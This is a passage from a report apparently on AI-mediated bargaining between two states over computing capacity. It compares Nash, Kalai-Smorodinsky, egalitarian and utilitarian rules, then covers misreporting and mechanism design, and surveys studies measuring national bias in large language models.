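All four rules would pass a swap test, because giving A the cautious utility and B the other swaps their shares exactly. But A would choose the utilitarian rule, and B would choose either of the two rules that give A 0.618. A broker that picks one of the rules therefore takes a side in a dispute that symmetry cannot settle.

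The gap can be much wider. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) rescaled every two-party problem so that each party's fallback is 0 and its best case is 1, then looked for the largest distance between the payoffs that different rules select. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky are never more than 0.372 apart, but the utilitarian rule can be 0.707 from both. In a case near this limit, the parties can get about 0.5 each, or one can get 1 and the other 0.01. The utilitarian rule selects the lopsided deal because its total is 1.01, compared with about 1.005 for the even one.

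B gets a smaller share of the capacity because it is risk-averse. If B's utility were 1 − *x*, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all split the capacity equally. According to Kıbrıs, both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules have the general property that a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

Whether this is unfair depends on what the rule is for. Nash meant his to describe what two rational, equally skilled bargainers would expect to agree on, and cautious people do tend to settle for less. Kıbrıs distinguishes this from an arbitrator's use of a rule to recommend a good compromise. B can object that it is cautious because it has little to spare, which many people would count as a reason to give it more. A can reply that it will go back to direct talks if the broker's proposals are much worse for it than those talks would be. B seems to have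 the better argument about fairness, but A's ability to leave limits what a mediator can achieve.

### Comparing one state's gains with another's

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules both assume that a unit of utility for A is comparable with a unit for B. Suppose someone counts A's units double, so that its utility is 2*x*. Nothing physical has changed, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares stay the same. Under the egalitarian rule, 2*x* = √(1 − *x*), and A's share falls from 0.618 to 0.390. Under the utilitarian rule, A's share rises from 0.75 to 0.938.

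The shares move in opposite directions because the rules compare utilities for different purposes, a distinction that Shapley (1967) drew in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*. If A gets more out of each gigawatt than B, a rule that aims for efficiency gives A more gigawatts to make the total gain as large as possible, while a rule that aims for equity gives A fewer because A needs fewer to be as well off as B.

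One might compare people by their health or income, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a gigawatt to matter twice as much to one state as to another, because a state's utility has to represent a government, an army and millions of citizens who disagree. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) works around this by putting each party's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them. This stops a government from gaining by quoting bigger numbers, but it also assumes that every party's best case matters equally, so a state with a trivial interest in the outcome would count as much as one whose survival depended on it. A treaty could instead equalise something measurable, such as gigawatts or months of delay, as long as both governments accept that they are choosing a proxy.

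### Whose fallback counts

Now suppose A has secured a private supply of chips, so failed talks would be worth 0.2 to it instead of 0. B's fallback stays at 0.

Under Nash's rule, the broker maximises (*x* − 0.2)√(1 − *x*). The condition becomes 2(1 − *x*) = *x* − 0.2, so *x* = 2.2/3 = 0.733. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A's best possible gain is now 0.8. B's best possible gain also falls, to √0.8 = 0.894, because A must get at least 0.2. Solving (*x* − 0.2)/0.8 = √(1 − *x*)/0.894 gives *x* = 0.694. The egalitarian rule requires *x* − 0.2 = √(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.725. Under the utilitarian rule, *x* stays at 0.75.

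A's stronger fallback increases its share most under the egalitarian rule, by 0.107, compared with 0.076 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 0.067 under Nash.

A can gain this advantage by buying chips or by threatening B. If A credibly promises to block B's chip imports should the talks fail, and this lowers B's fallback from 0 to −0.2 without lowering A's own, then A's share becomes 0.735 under Nash, 0.725 under the egalitarian rule and 0.656 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. A never has to carry out the threat. In a later theory of Nash's, each party chooses its threat to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the resulting deal can be worse than if everyone had pursued their own interests.

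A treaty can discourage such threats by fixing the disagreement point as it stood before they were made, as with pre-war borders. It would have to define each state's fallback in terms the broker can check, since each state has a reason to exaggerate its own. But no treaty can make the real fallback irrelevant. If A can get 0.7 by walking away, it will refuse a deal worth 0.618, even if the baseline is fair.

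A sensible compromise is to split the gains from the agreed baseline and change that split only when a state would otherwise leave, by just enough to make it stay. States would then no longer gain from small threats, though they would still gain from very large ones. Under the egalitarian split, for example, A already gets 0.618, so a fallback of 0.2 would gain it nothing, but a fallback of 0.7 would get it 0.7.

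Side disputes can also shift the fallback, or disagreement point. Kapeller and Steinerberger imagine parties who can take minor items to a court that decides at random, with each decision shifting that point slightly in favor of one party or the other. In their example, Nash's rule gives the parties 1 and 0.5, and on average the random shifts help the party with 0.5 and hurt the other. The party with 0.5 therefore has a reason to keep litigating even if the court is unbiased. The same incentive exists under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule but is much weaker when the shifts are small. If A and B use an arbiter for details and a mediator for the main bargain, they should probably finish the main bargain first.

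### What people choose

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the rules on 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. They could chat, make any offers they liked and see what both sides would earn. The experimenters ran 12 versions, varying how many eggs each participant's hens laid, how heavily the eggs were taxed and how many hens each participant would get if the pair failed to agree.

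The most common agreement gave both people equal earnings. The results supported efficiency, symmetry, independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance, and both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky predicted the agreements poorly. In five versions, equal earnings left one person with less than their fallback. A significant fraction of pairs still chose equal earnings, but rarely when one person had to give up 62% or more of their fallback. On average, the agreements came closest to a rule called "deal-me-out", which picks the split nearest to equal earnings that leaves nobody below their fallback. This is essentially the compromise just described for threats, so people may find it natural as well as useful.

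The participants earned about €11, or roughly the same in yen, and did not answer to generals or voters. They also shared a currency, which A and B do not. But the appeal of equality in whatever both sides can see may carry over. The public in each state will see gigawatts, and may well expect each state to get 1.5. None of the four rules gives that answer here, so a broker using any of them would have to explain the division in B.

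### Three or more states

Nash's rule extends easily to more parties, by multiplying all their gains together, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, describe a case in which it gives three parties 0.6 each although 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 is possible. The extra 0.1 would make nobody worse off, but the parties' fractions would no longer be equal. The lexicographic maxmin rule fixes this by making the worst-off party's gain as large as possible, then the next worst-off party's, and so on, with gains measured as fractions of each party's best case. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that this rule follows from a modified version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms.

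When there are more than two parties, some of them can also leave together. Suppose three states could share gains of 1, and any two could get 0.9 without the third. Nash's rule gives each state a third, because it depends only on the full deal and the outcome if all talks collapse. Any two could do better by leaving and taking 0.45 each. Treutlein shows that Nash's rule can be unstable in this way, and that cooperation between two parties can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A small state in a treaty among seven should therefore worry about what the other six would do without it. According to Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, when a theory accounts for such coalitions, egalitarian rules are the only monotonic ones that also meet some other weak conditions.

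### Agreeing on a rule in advance

If A's delegate is committed to Nash's rule and B's to Kalai-Smorodinsky, they may fail to agree even though each is fair by its own standard. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists differing notions of fairness as one of the challenges for cooperation between AI agents.

One proposal is a game by Eric van Damme, described by Kıbrıs, in which each party names a rule. If the rules give conflicting answers, neither party may receive more than its own rule awarded it, and both rules are applied again to the remaining options. In the example, A's rule keeps giving A 0.667, because independence makes the lost options irrelevant. B's rule depends on best cases, which have shrunk, so the share it gives A rises from 0.618 to 0.644, then 0.656, and on towards 0.667. For a large class of rules, the game's only equilibrium is for both parties to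 name Nash's. This is a neat argument for Nash, but Kıbrıs notes that a different procedure can lead to Kalai-Smorodinsky, so B could reasonably object to the game itself.

Choosing the rule before the first dispute arises, like the list of relevant facts, is more promising. Suppose each state is equally likely to be in A's position or B's next time, and that the utilities are comparable. Each state's expected utility is then 0.625 under the utilitarian rule, 0.622 under Nash and 0.618 under the other two. Once the states know their positions, the choice of rule can change A's utility by 0.132, but beforehand it changes either state's expected utility by at most 0.007. In this example, choosing the egalitarian rule over the utilitarian one would lower each state's expected utility by that 0.007 but raise the utility of the worse position from 0.5 to 0.618.

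In practice, the two governments will know something about their positions before they sign. If B is always the more cautious state and A always has the stronger fallback, both can work out which rule suits them. A may ask for a weighted version of Nash's rule, which raises the two gains to different powers and keeps every axiom except symmetry. A weight of two-thirds would give A 0.8 of the capacity. A swap test would detect a weight given to A by name, but not one given to whichever state has more computing capacity. The governments would then bargain over the rule too, and B might accept a less favourable one in exchange for a disagreement point that later threats cannot change.

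## Getting honest information from states that gain by misreporting

Every rule for dividing the gains relies on numbers from the two governments, and each government can gain by misreporting its own. A private supply of chips raised A's share under Nash's rule from 0.667 to 0.733, and if the broker cannot check, A gets the same increase by falsely claiming to have one. The same problem arises if the broker splits the gains from an agreed baseline and adjusts the split only to stop a state from leaving. A would then get 0.7 by falsely reporting a fallback of 0.7.

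B can also lie, hiding its caution to raise its share under Nash's rule from a third to a half. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies what happens when both sides misstate their attitudes to risk. For a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai-Smorodinsky, one stable outcome is the division the parties would reach by trading at market prices with equal budgets. With only gigawatts to divide, each side would get half. If A and B lie equally well about their caution, the choice between the two rules may hardly matter.

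Misreporting favours the state that lies better. Suppose B's parliament publishes its energy and defence budgets and A keeps its own secret. The broker then works with B's real numbers and A's invented ones, and whatever A gains by lying comes out of B's share. The broker still passes any swap test, because it applies the same rule to both states, and swapping their names also swaps which one is lying and therefore which one gains. Forethought concedes that no design can rule this out entirely, but economists have worked out fairly precisely how much of the problem a good design can remove.

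### Incentive compatibility

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each party does best by telling the truth when it expects the other to do the same. Let *t* be what a state privately knows, such as its fallback, and let *U*(*r* | *t*) be its expected utility when it reports *r* and the truth is *t*. The condition is *U*(*t* | *t*) ≥ *U*(*r* | *t*) for every possible report *r*. A fixed equal split satisfies this condition because the broker ignores the parties' reports. Nash's rule violates it when the broker doesn't check the reported fallbacks, because a state can then gain by misreporting its own.

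If a result can't be achieved by a procedure in which both parties report to a broker and neither gains by lying, no other procedure can achieve it, even one with long interviews and many rounds of offers. This is the revelation principle, which Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Suppose both parties play some procedure as well as they can. A broker could instead ask each party for the truth, work out what that party would have done in the original procedure, and do it on the party's behalf. The outcome would be the same, and neither party would gain by lying, because the broker would then be acting for it on false information.

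### What no broker can do

Suppose A has an unused allowance to build one gigawatt and might sell it to B. Each state knows what the allowance is worth to itself but can only estimate what it is worth to the other. A perfect broker would complete the sale whenever B values the allowance more than A does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under the following conditions, no procedure can be incentive-compatible and also complete every worthwhile sale and no others. The buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a sale is worthwhile. Both parties are risk-neutral and value an extra dollar the same however much money they have. Either party can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose. No outsider puts in money.

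Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, in billions of dollars. The worthwhile sales then create 1/6 of a billion dollars on average. To complete all of them while keeping A and B honest, the broker has to leave each with that whole amount on average. That adds up to twice what the sales create, so an outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6 of a billion.

Without a subsidy, the best any procedure can do here is to complete a sale only when B's value exceeds A's by at least 1/4. In one very simple procedure that achieves this, each state names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if B's is higher. A asks for more than the allowance is worth to it, and B offers less. If the allowance is worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B, A asks for 0.583 and B offers 0.55, so they miss a sale that would have produced a gain of 0.2. The procedure completes only 56% of the worthwhile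 sales, but these are the more valuable ones and yield 84% of the possible gains. A broker that maximised its own profit would complete a sale only when the gap was at least 1/2, which yields half the possible gains. A and B should therefore not let the broker's operator set its own fees.

States could avoid the theorem's result in several ways, though most are awkward for them. They could sign up before they know their own values and give up the right to withdraw. An arbiter might have the power on paper to hold them to this, but nobody can make a state stay. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that fully efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough.

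Another way out is for everyone to know that some particular deal is better than no deal. This is closer to the situation of A and B, who both want a ceiling. But *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) finds that in this case, if the two fallbacks are independent, a broker that always secures an efficient deal and keeps both sides honest cannot give a state more for having a better fallback. If claiming a better fallback earned A a larger share and never put the deal at risk, A would always claim one. The paper proves that the same holds for correlated fallbacks if the Pareto frontier is a straight line and every combination of fallbacks is possible.

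This is a problem for the egalitarian rule. Suppose the parties can pay each other in money and their fallbacks are independent. Van Damme and Lang show that a procedure that keeps both honest and gives them equal expected gains over their true fallbacks must end in disagreement, except possibly when both fallbacks are as bad as they could be. A fixed split avoids this waste and lets both governments keep their fallbacks secret, which they may want to do anyway, but it may look unfair to a state whose fallback really is good.

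Inspection is an AI broker's most promising way around the theorem, which applies only to facts that stay private. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, consider private facts that can be checked by the time the parties carry out the deal. The contract can then set different terms for each possible truth, so it doesn't have to give the parties a reason to report honestly. A treaty could give A 0.733 of the capacity if inspectors find the private chip supply and 0.667 if they don't. This should work for chips and power lines, but probably not for a government's willingness to fight.

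### Myerson's neutral bargaining solution

When facts stay private, a fair rule has to compromise between A and B, and also between the different positions A might secretly be in. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) extends Nash's rule to this case with the neutral bargaining solution. It starts from the idea that a deal is fair if it gives the same result, on average, as tossing a coin to decide which party dictates the terms. Whoever wins the toss must still offer terms that leave the other willing to take part.

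*Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* (Salamanca) gives an example that adapts easily to A and B. A is selling B a data centre, and only A knows whether the chips inside are good. The centre is worth 5 to A and 10 to B if the chips are good, and 0 to A and 5 to B if they are poor, so a sale would create a gain of 5 either way. B thinks there is a 40% chance that the chips are good.

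If A sets the terms, it could demand a price of 7, the centre's average value to B. A would gain 2 if the chips were good and 7 if they were poor. Alternatively, A could charge B the centre's full value based on what A reports, 10 for good chips and 5 for poor ones, with the sale going ahead only half the time when A reports good chips. If the chips are poor, A expects to gain 5 whether it lies or not, so it gains nothing by lying. If they are good, it expects to gain 2.5.

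A prefers the second plan if the chips are good and the first if they are poor. But A can't choose on that basis, because a demand for 7 would then reveal that the chips were poor, and B would refuse. A needs a plan it could defend whether the chips are good or poor, which Salamanca calls an "inscrutable compromise". Salamanca argues, following Myerson, that this is the second plan, because B breaks even on that plan whatever B concludes about the chips.

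If B dictates, its best plan is to offer almost nothing, which A accepts only if the chips are poor. This plan gives B an average gain of 3. Tossing a coin between the two dictators' plans gives A an expected gain of 1.25 with good chips and 2.5 with poor ones, and gives B 1.5. No other honest plan would leave B better off and also leave A better off whether its chips are good or poor, so the coin toss is the neutral solution. In other cases the coin toss is wasteful. Myerson then measures gains in "virtual utility", which adjusts each party's utility to account for the need to keep it honest, and looks for a deal that is efficient and equitable in those units.

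Under this solution, a centre with good chips sells only a quarter of the time, although the sale would always create a gain. Because a centre with poor chips always sells, both governments would know after a failed sale that the chips are good, and would want to reopen the talks. If A expects that, it will say that poor chips are good and wait. Van Damme and Lang make this objection in general terms and conclude that theorists do not yet have a good solution for parties who cannot commit themselves. An AI broker could commit to never reopening a case, but it could not stop the two governments from negotiating directly.

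### Asking only for directions

Another approach is to ask the states for less information. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) describes a mediator that receives only each party's ideal deal and, for any draft, the direction in which that party would most like the draft to move. The paper calls the source of these answers a "direction oracle". The mediator never learns how much any party values anything.

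The draft is a list of numbers, *x*. Let *x*\*ᵢ be party *i*'s ideal draft, and let *d*ᵢ(*x*) be an arrow of length 1 pointing in its preferred direction. At each step *k*, the mediator revises the draft by the formula

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + αₖ Σᵢ ‖*x*ₖ − *x*\*ᵢ‖ *d*ᵢ(*x*ₖ),

where αₖ sets the size of the step and ‖*x*ₖ − *x*\*ᵢ‖ is the distance from the draft to the party's ideal. A party therefore pulls harder the further it is from what it wants.

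For example, suppose A wants the treaty's threshold for extra rules on large sites to be 600 megawatts, B wants 400, and the first draft sets it at 560. A pulls the threshold up with a force of 40, and B pulls it down with a force of 160. With a step size of 0.25, the threshold moves to 530, then to 515, and so on towards 500. If the two pulls were always equal, they would cancel and the threshold would stay at 560, so whoever wrote the first draft would determine the threshold.

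The method's main guarantee is that it approaches a set of drafts from which no small change helps everyone, whatever the starting draft. This requires the steps to shrink at a suitable rate, along with several assumptions. Each party's dissatisfaction must grow at an increasing rate as the draft moves away from its ideal, without sudden jumps. The range of possible drafts must have no gaps or dents, and the efficient drafts must lie away from its edges. A government with a red line breaks the assumption about jumps if, for example, it is content at 500 megawatts but unwilling to sign at 501.

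The method is also symmetric, and a party gains nothing by exaggerating the strength of its preferences. In one experiment with ten simulated agents, Gupta and colleagues inflated the stated preferences of half the agents. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results shifted strongly towards the exaggerators, while the new method still gave a balanced result.

But a party can still lie about what it wants. If A says that its ideal is 800 megawatts, the method settles at 600, which is what A really wanted. B can reply by claiming to want 200, and the state that better disguises its aims again has the advantage. For a single number, a rule that is harder to manipulate is to take the middle one of A's figure, B's figure and a default agreed beforehand. With a default of 500, A gets 500 whether it says 600 or 800. As long as each state prefers thresholds closer to its ideal, neither can gain by lying.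 The states will then argue over the default instead, but they can settle it before either knows which threshold it will want.

The method has other problems when used for a treaty. It ignores the disagreement point, so it could propose a deal worse for B than walking away. When a draft covers several issues, the result can depend on whether the parties measure time in months or years, because the unit changes the distances. Most governments also could not state an exact direction. The mediator can estimate one from yes-or-no questions about pairs of drafts, but Gupta and colleagues tested up to 10,000 such questions for each party at each step. Only an AI delegate could answer that many, and it would have to know its government's wishes very well.

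### When the states disagree about facts

A and B may differ in what they expect as well as in what they want. A broker can then end up favouring one of them even if both report honestly. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for several principals with different beliefs.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour. An agent that always gave their interests the same fixed weights could not carry out the bet.

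Critch and Russell prove a similar general result. A policy is Pareto-optimal by the principals' starting beliefs only if the agent judges each principal's interests using that principal's beliefs, and multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has since observed. The new weight is proportional to *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*o*), where *w*ᵢ is the starting weight and *P*ᵢ(*o*) is that probability.

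Suppose the broker will divide the 3 gigawatts after an inspection in a third country, C, which both states worry about. A puts the probability of a clean result at 0.9, and B puts it at 0.5. Each state starts with a weight of 0.5. After a clean result, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B. Dividing by the total of 0.70 gives A 0.64 and B 0.36. After a bad result, A would have 0.17 and B 0.83. Each state expects, by its own beliefs, a final weight of about 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it started with, so both have a reason to sign.

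The effect on the deal can be much larger than the change in the weights. With the utilities used earlier, *x* for A and √(1 − *x*) for B, equal weights give A 75% of the capacity. A gets 92% after the clean inspection and would have got nothing after a bad one. Five clean inspections in a row would bring A's weight to 0.95 if the two states' predictions stayed the same.

B might still call this broker impartial. B agreed to the rule and would have gained in the same way if the beliefs had been reversed. The broker does not favor A and would pass a swap test. The result also matches what B wanted when it signed, since the bet was a good one given B's beliefs.

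B's objections seem stronger to a government that has to live with the result. Giving a 50% chance to something that then happens is hardly a mistake, and B's citizens need electricity just as much as they did before the inspection. The ministers who accepted the odds may have left office. Even if nobody lies, the rule favours the state with better intelligence agencies over time, because it will tend to win such bets. Critch and Russell add the condition that the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled, which is a strong assumption for rival states with no court above them.

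The theorem also leaves out misreporting, because it assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change its mind on learning it. If the broker had to rely on A's word, A could gain by claiming to be certain of a clean result. Its share after a clean result would rise from 92% to 94%, and it would lose nothing after a bad result, because it already gets nothing then. The problem would be worse if the inspection were of A's own sites, since A could influence the result it was betting on.

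A and B could keep the weights fixed and give up the gains from betting. If they want to bet on events, they should probably write the bet into the treaty as a separate clause that limits what either can lose. Critch and Russell's suggestion of making such bets explicit would allow this. B could then lose the bet without the broker giving its interests less weight in every later decision. An arbiter or a verifier should not shift weights at all, because whether two halls are one site does not depend on who predicted the last inspection correctly.

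## Measuring whether a model favours some states over others

A broker with a fair rule and honest reports would still fail one of the states if the model inside it judged the other more kindly on the same facts. This tendency is its national lean. The most direct way to measure it is to write *n* mirrored cases, have the model score both versions of each, and average the differences:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*s*ᵢ(A) − *s*ᵢ(B)]

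Here *s*ᵢ(A) is the score in case *i* when A is the state being judged, and *s*ᵢ(B) is the score when B takes its place. If *L* is well above zero, the model favours A. Researchers have used this design and several looser ones, and their results differ on which countries the models favour.

### One policy, different sponsors

The experiment in Chupilkin's *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) matches the formula most closely. It uses two bland policies, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. A sentence after each description names the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter, and nothing else changes. Four models rated every version ten times, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). The table gives the averages over both policies.

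| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat, asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Gemini rated the same text 49 points lower with Russia's name on it than with America's. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, showed no significant differences until Chupilkin asked for a short justification with each score. Its ratings then fell by 23 points for Chinese sponsorship and 33 for Russian. The same request raised Gemini's scores for China and Russia by 19 and 16 points, though both stayed well below its scores for the West. An arbiter has to give reasons, so a test that collects only scores could be badly misleading about how a model would behave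 in that role.

The models' justifications suggest how the names affect the scores. In DeepSeek's, "EU support adds credibility", but Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives". Considering the sponsor can be reasonable, since a government that sponsors a system for reporting cyberattacks might get to read the reports. Chupilkin accepts that trust in a sponsor can be relevant, but objects that the models factor it in without being asked and without disclosing how much it counted. Considering the sponsor is harder to defend for customs paperwork, where naming Russia still lowered Gemini's score by 48.5 points. A and B would have to decide whether a proposal's sponsor belongs on their list of irrelevant facts.

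The experiment's main weakness is that it has only two policies. With Claude, naming Russia as the sponsor lowered the score by 1 point on the customs policy and about 29 on the cyber policy, so the average of 15 is far from both. More runs of the same two policies would not help much. Suppose the gap between two sponsors varies from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 10 points, and from run to run with a standard deviation of 5. With *n* policies and *r* runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is √(10²/*n* + 5²/*nr*). Two policies run ten times each give a standard error of 7.2 points, while twenty policies run once each give 2.5 with the same total number of runs.

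Every version named a sponsor, so the scores can't show whether naming China lowers a rating or naming America raises it. A version with no sponsor would have shown which.

### Votes on United Nations resolutions

The same four models look very different in Chupilkin (2026), *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*. Chupilkin gave each model 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted on divided votes between 1946 and 2025, and asked it to answer "support", "abstain" or "oppose". Chupilkin instructed each model to judge the content and not to assume that it represented any country, then compared the answers with real states' votes in two ways.

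The first is the S-score, a measure of plain agreement. It counts opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1. If *m*ᵥ is the model's answer on resolution *v*, *c*ᵥ is the country's vote, and they have *N* resolutions in common, then

*S* = 1 − Σᵥ(*m*ᵥ − *c*ᵥ)² / 4*N*.

Suppose a model and a country agree on two resolutions, differ by one step on a third (one supports, the other abstains) and take opposite sides on a fourth. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 4, so *S* = 1 − 5/16 = 0.69. *S* ranges from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement.

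Two parties that both support most resolutions get a high S-score. China supported 84.8% of the resolutions it voted on, so a model that always answered "support" without reading anything would score between 0.85 and 0.96 with China, depending on how many of China's other votes were abstentions.

The second method, an ideal-point model, is meant to correct for this by giving more weight to the resolutions that divide states most sharply. It places each state or AI model at a position θ on a line, with the United States towards the high end. For each resolution, a number β measures how strongly it separates the two ends. A state or AI model's inclination to support the resolution is *Z* = βθ + ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two cut-off points, which differ between resolutions, turn *Z* into a vote.

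For example, suppose β is −1 and that actors support the resolution when *Z* is above −1 and oppose it when *Z* is below −1.5. An actor at θ = 0 has an 84% chance of supporting it, and an actor at θ = 2 has a 16% chance. If β were 0, both would have an 84% chance, and their votes would carry no information about their positions. The method estimates the θs, βs and cut-offs together from the whole voting record.

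The next table compares each model with the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China). The last three columns cover 2001 to 2025.

| Model | Share supported | Closest by S-score | Closest by ideal point | Ideal-point distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | China | Russia | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | China | Russia | 2.27 |
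| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | China | Russia | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 37.8% | France | France | 1.46 |

All four models, including the three built by American companies, were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the UN Security Council when measured by ideal point. When measured by S-score, those three were still farthest from the United States, but DeepSeek was farthest from China.

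China and Russia both voted for 2,104 of the resolutions that the United States opposed. GPT-5 supported 96.1% of these, compared with 97.3% of all resolutions. DeepSeek supported 36.1%, also close to its overall rate. For these two models, the figures mostly reflect how readily each supports UN resolutions in general, rather than a rejection of American foreign policy. Claude supported 65.2%, noticeably less than its rate for the other resolutions.

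The ideal-point model can only partly fix this. GPT-5 withheld its support from only about 150 texts in eight decades, so there is little evidence of what it would decline to support. Rewriting each resolution to call for the opposite would be a useful extra check. An AI model that supported both versions would be responding to the official tone.

Chupilkin notes further limits. Each model answered only once per resolution, to one English prompt. Placing each model on a single line also hides differences between issues, so a model could be close to Russia on average and still disagree with it sharply about Ukraine. The prompt also gave each resolution's title, date and document number, so a model's answers might have drawn on memorised parts of the real debate.

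### Why the two tests point in opposite directions

Three of these models rated policies lower when Russia supported them, but their votes gave them ideal points closer to Russia's than to any other permanent member's. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. As a simplification, suppose a model's approval is the sum of two parts, *g*(text) + *h*(sponsor). The endorsement experiment holds the text fixed, so *g* cancels and the difference in approval between US and Russian sponsorship is *h*(US) − *h*(Russia). The UN study varies the text and usually mentions no sponsor, so it mostly measures *g*.

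A person who believed in a right to food and distrusted the Kremlin would produce both results. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which the Assembly adopted by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. The resolution calls hunger "an outrage and a violation of human dignity", but it also contains more contestable provisions on trade and the transfer of technology. A government votes on the whole text with its interests in mind, whereas the models seem to endorse the principle. All four models also supported a 2024 resolution on weapons in space whose preamble welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia.

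Researchers could measure both parts at once by attaching randomly chosen sponsors to the UN texts. This would also test whether the two parts simply add together, which is doubtful because Claude treated Russia very differently on customs and on cyberattacks.

Only the endorsement experiment measures national lean as defined above, because it shows the model the same facts under different names. A model with no lean could vote differently from the United States because of what the resolutions said. The UN result still matters for a mediator. If A drafts its proposals in the language of universal principles and B writes bluntly about its interests, a model that readily approves text in the UN's style may rate A's drafts as more reasonable. Swapping the names would not reveal this, because each argument would keep its wording.

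### Historical quarrels, disputed land and crises

Older benchmarks used real disputes, which are vivid but make the results hard to interpret. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 events from conflicts among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event they wrote a neutral description and a statement of each side's view, then asked four models to choose one view, both or neither. They ran each of the 14 events between the United States and China three times. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time and the Chinese view 19%. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, chose the American view 31% of the time and the Chinese view 21%, and called both equally correct 38% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American view 71% of the time.

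It isn't clear what a fair result would be, because one country may have been right more often or its statements may have been better written. Salnikov and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that each country's view appeared under the other's name. GPT-4o-mini then answered that both views were wrong 43% of the time, up from 7% with the correct labels. That was probably the right answer in many cases. In one, the swap has China defending the early American sanctions against it. Swapping the countries in accounts of real events makes the accounts false, so a swap test needs invented facts.

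Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, introduced BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to, in the language of each claimant. The main measure compares how often a model names the country in control when asked in that country's language and when asked in a rival's. GPT-4 named it 76.9% of the time in the controlling country's language and 63.2% of the time in a rival's. Dividing the difference by the second figure gives a bias score of about 22%, where 0 would mean that language made no difference on average. Language affects models' judgements as well as their factual answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that it can change how the same model assesses the war in Ukraine.

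A model could score 0 and still favour particular states. The question "is this a territory of X or Y?" doesn't specify whether control or legal title should decide, so a model could use control for one dispute and law for another while answering consistently in every language. On the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries consider Syrian, GPT-4 named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. On Crimea, which Russia controls and most countries consider Ukrainian, it named Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian.

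In the CSIS test mentioned earlier, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), models giving foreign-policy advice recommended more escalation to some countries than to others. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", and substituting real countries produced 66,473 questions. When the choice was between using force and not using it, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia.

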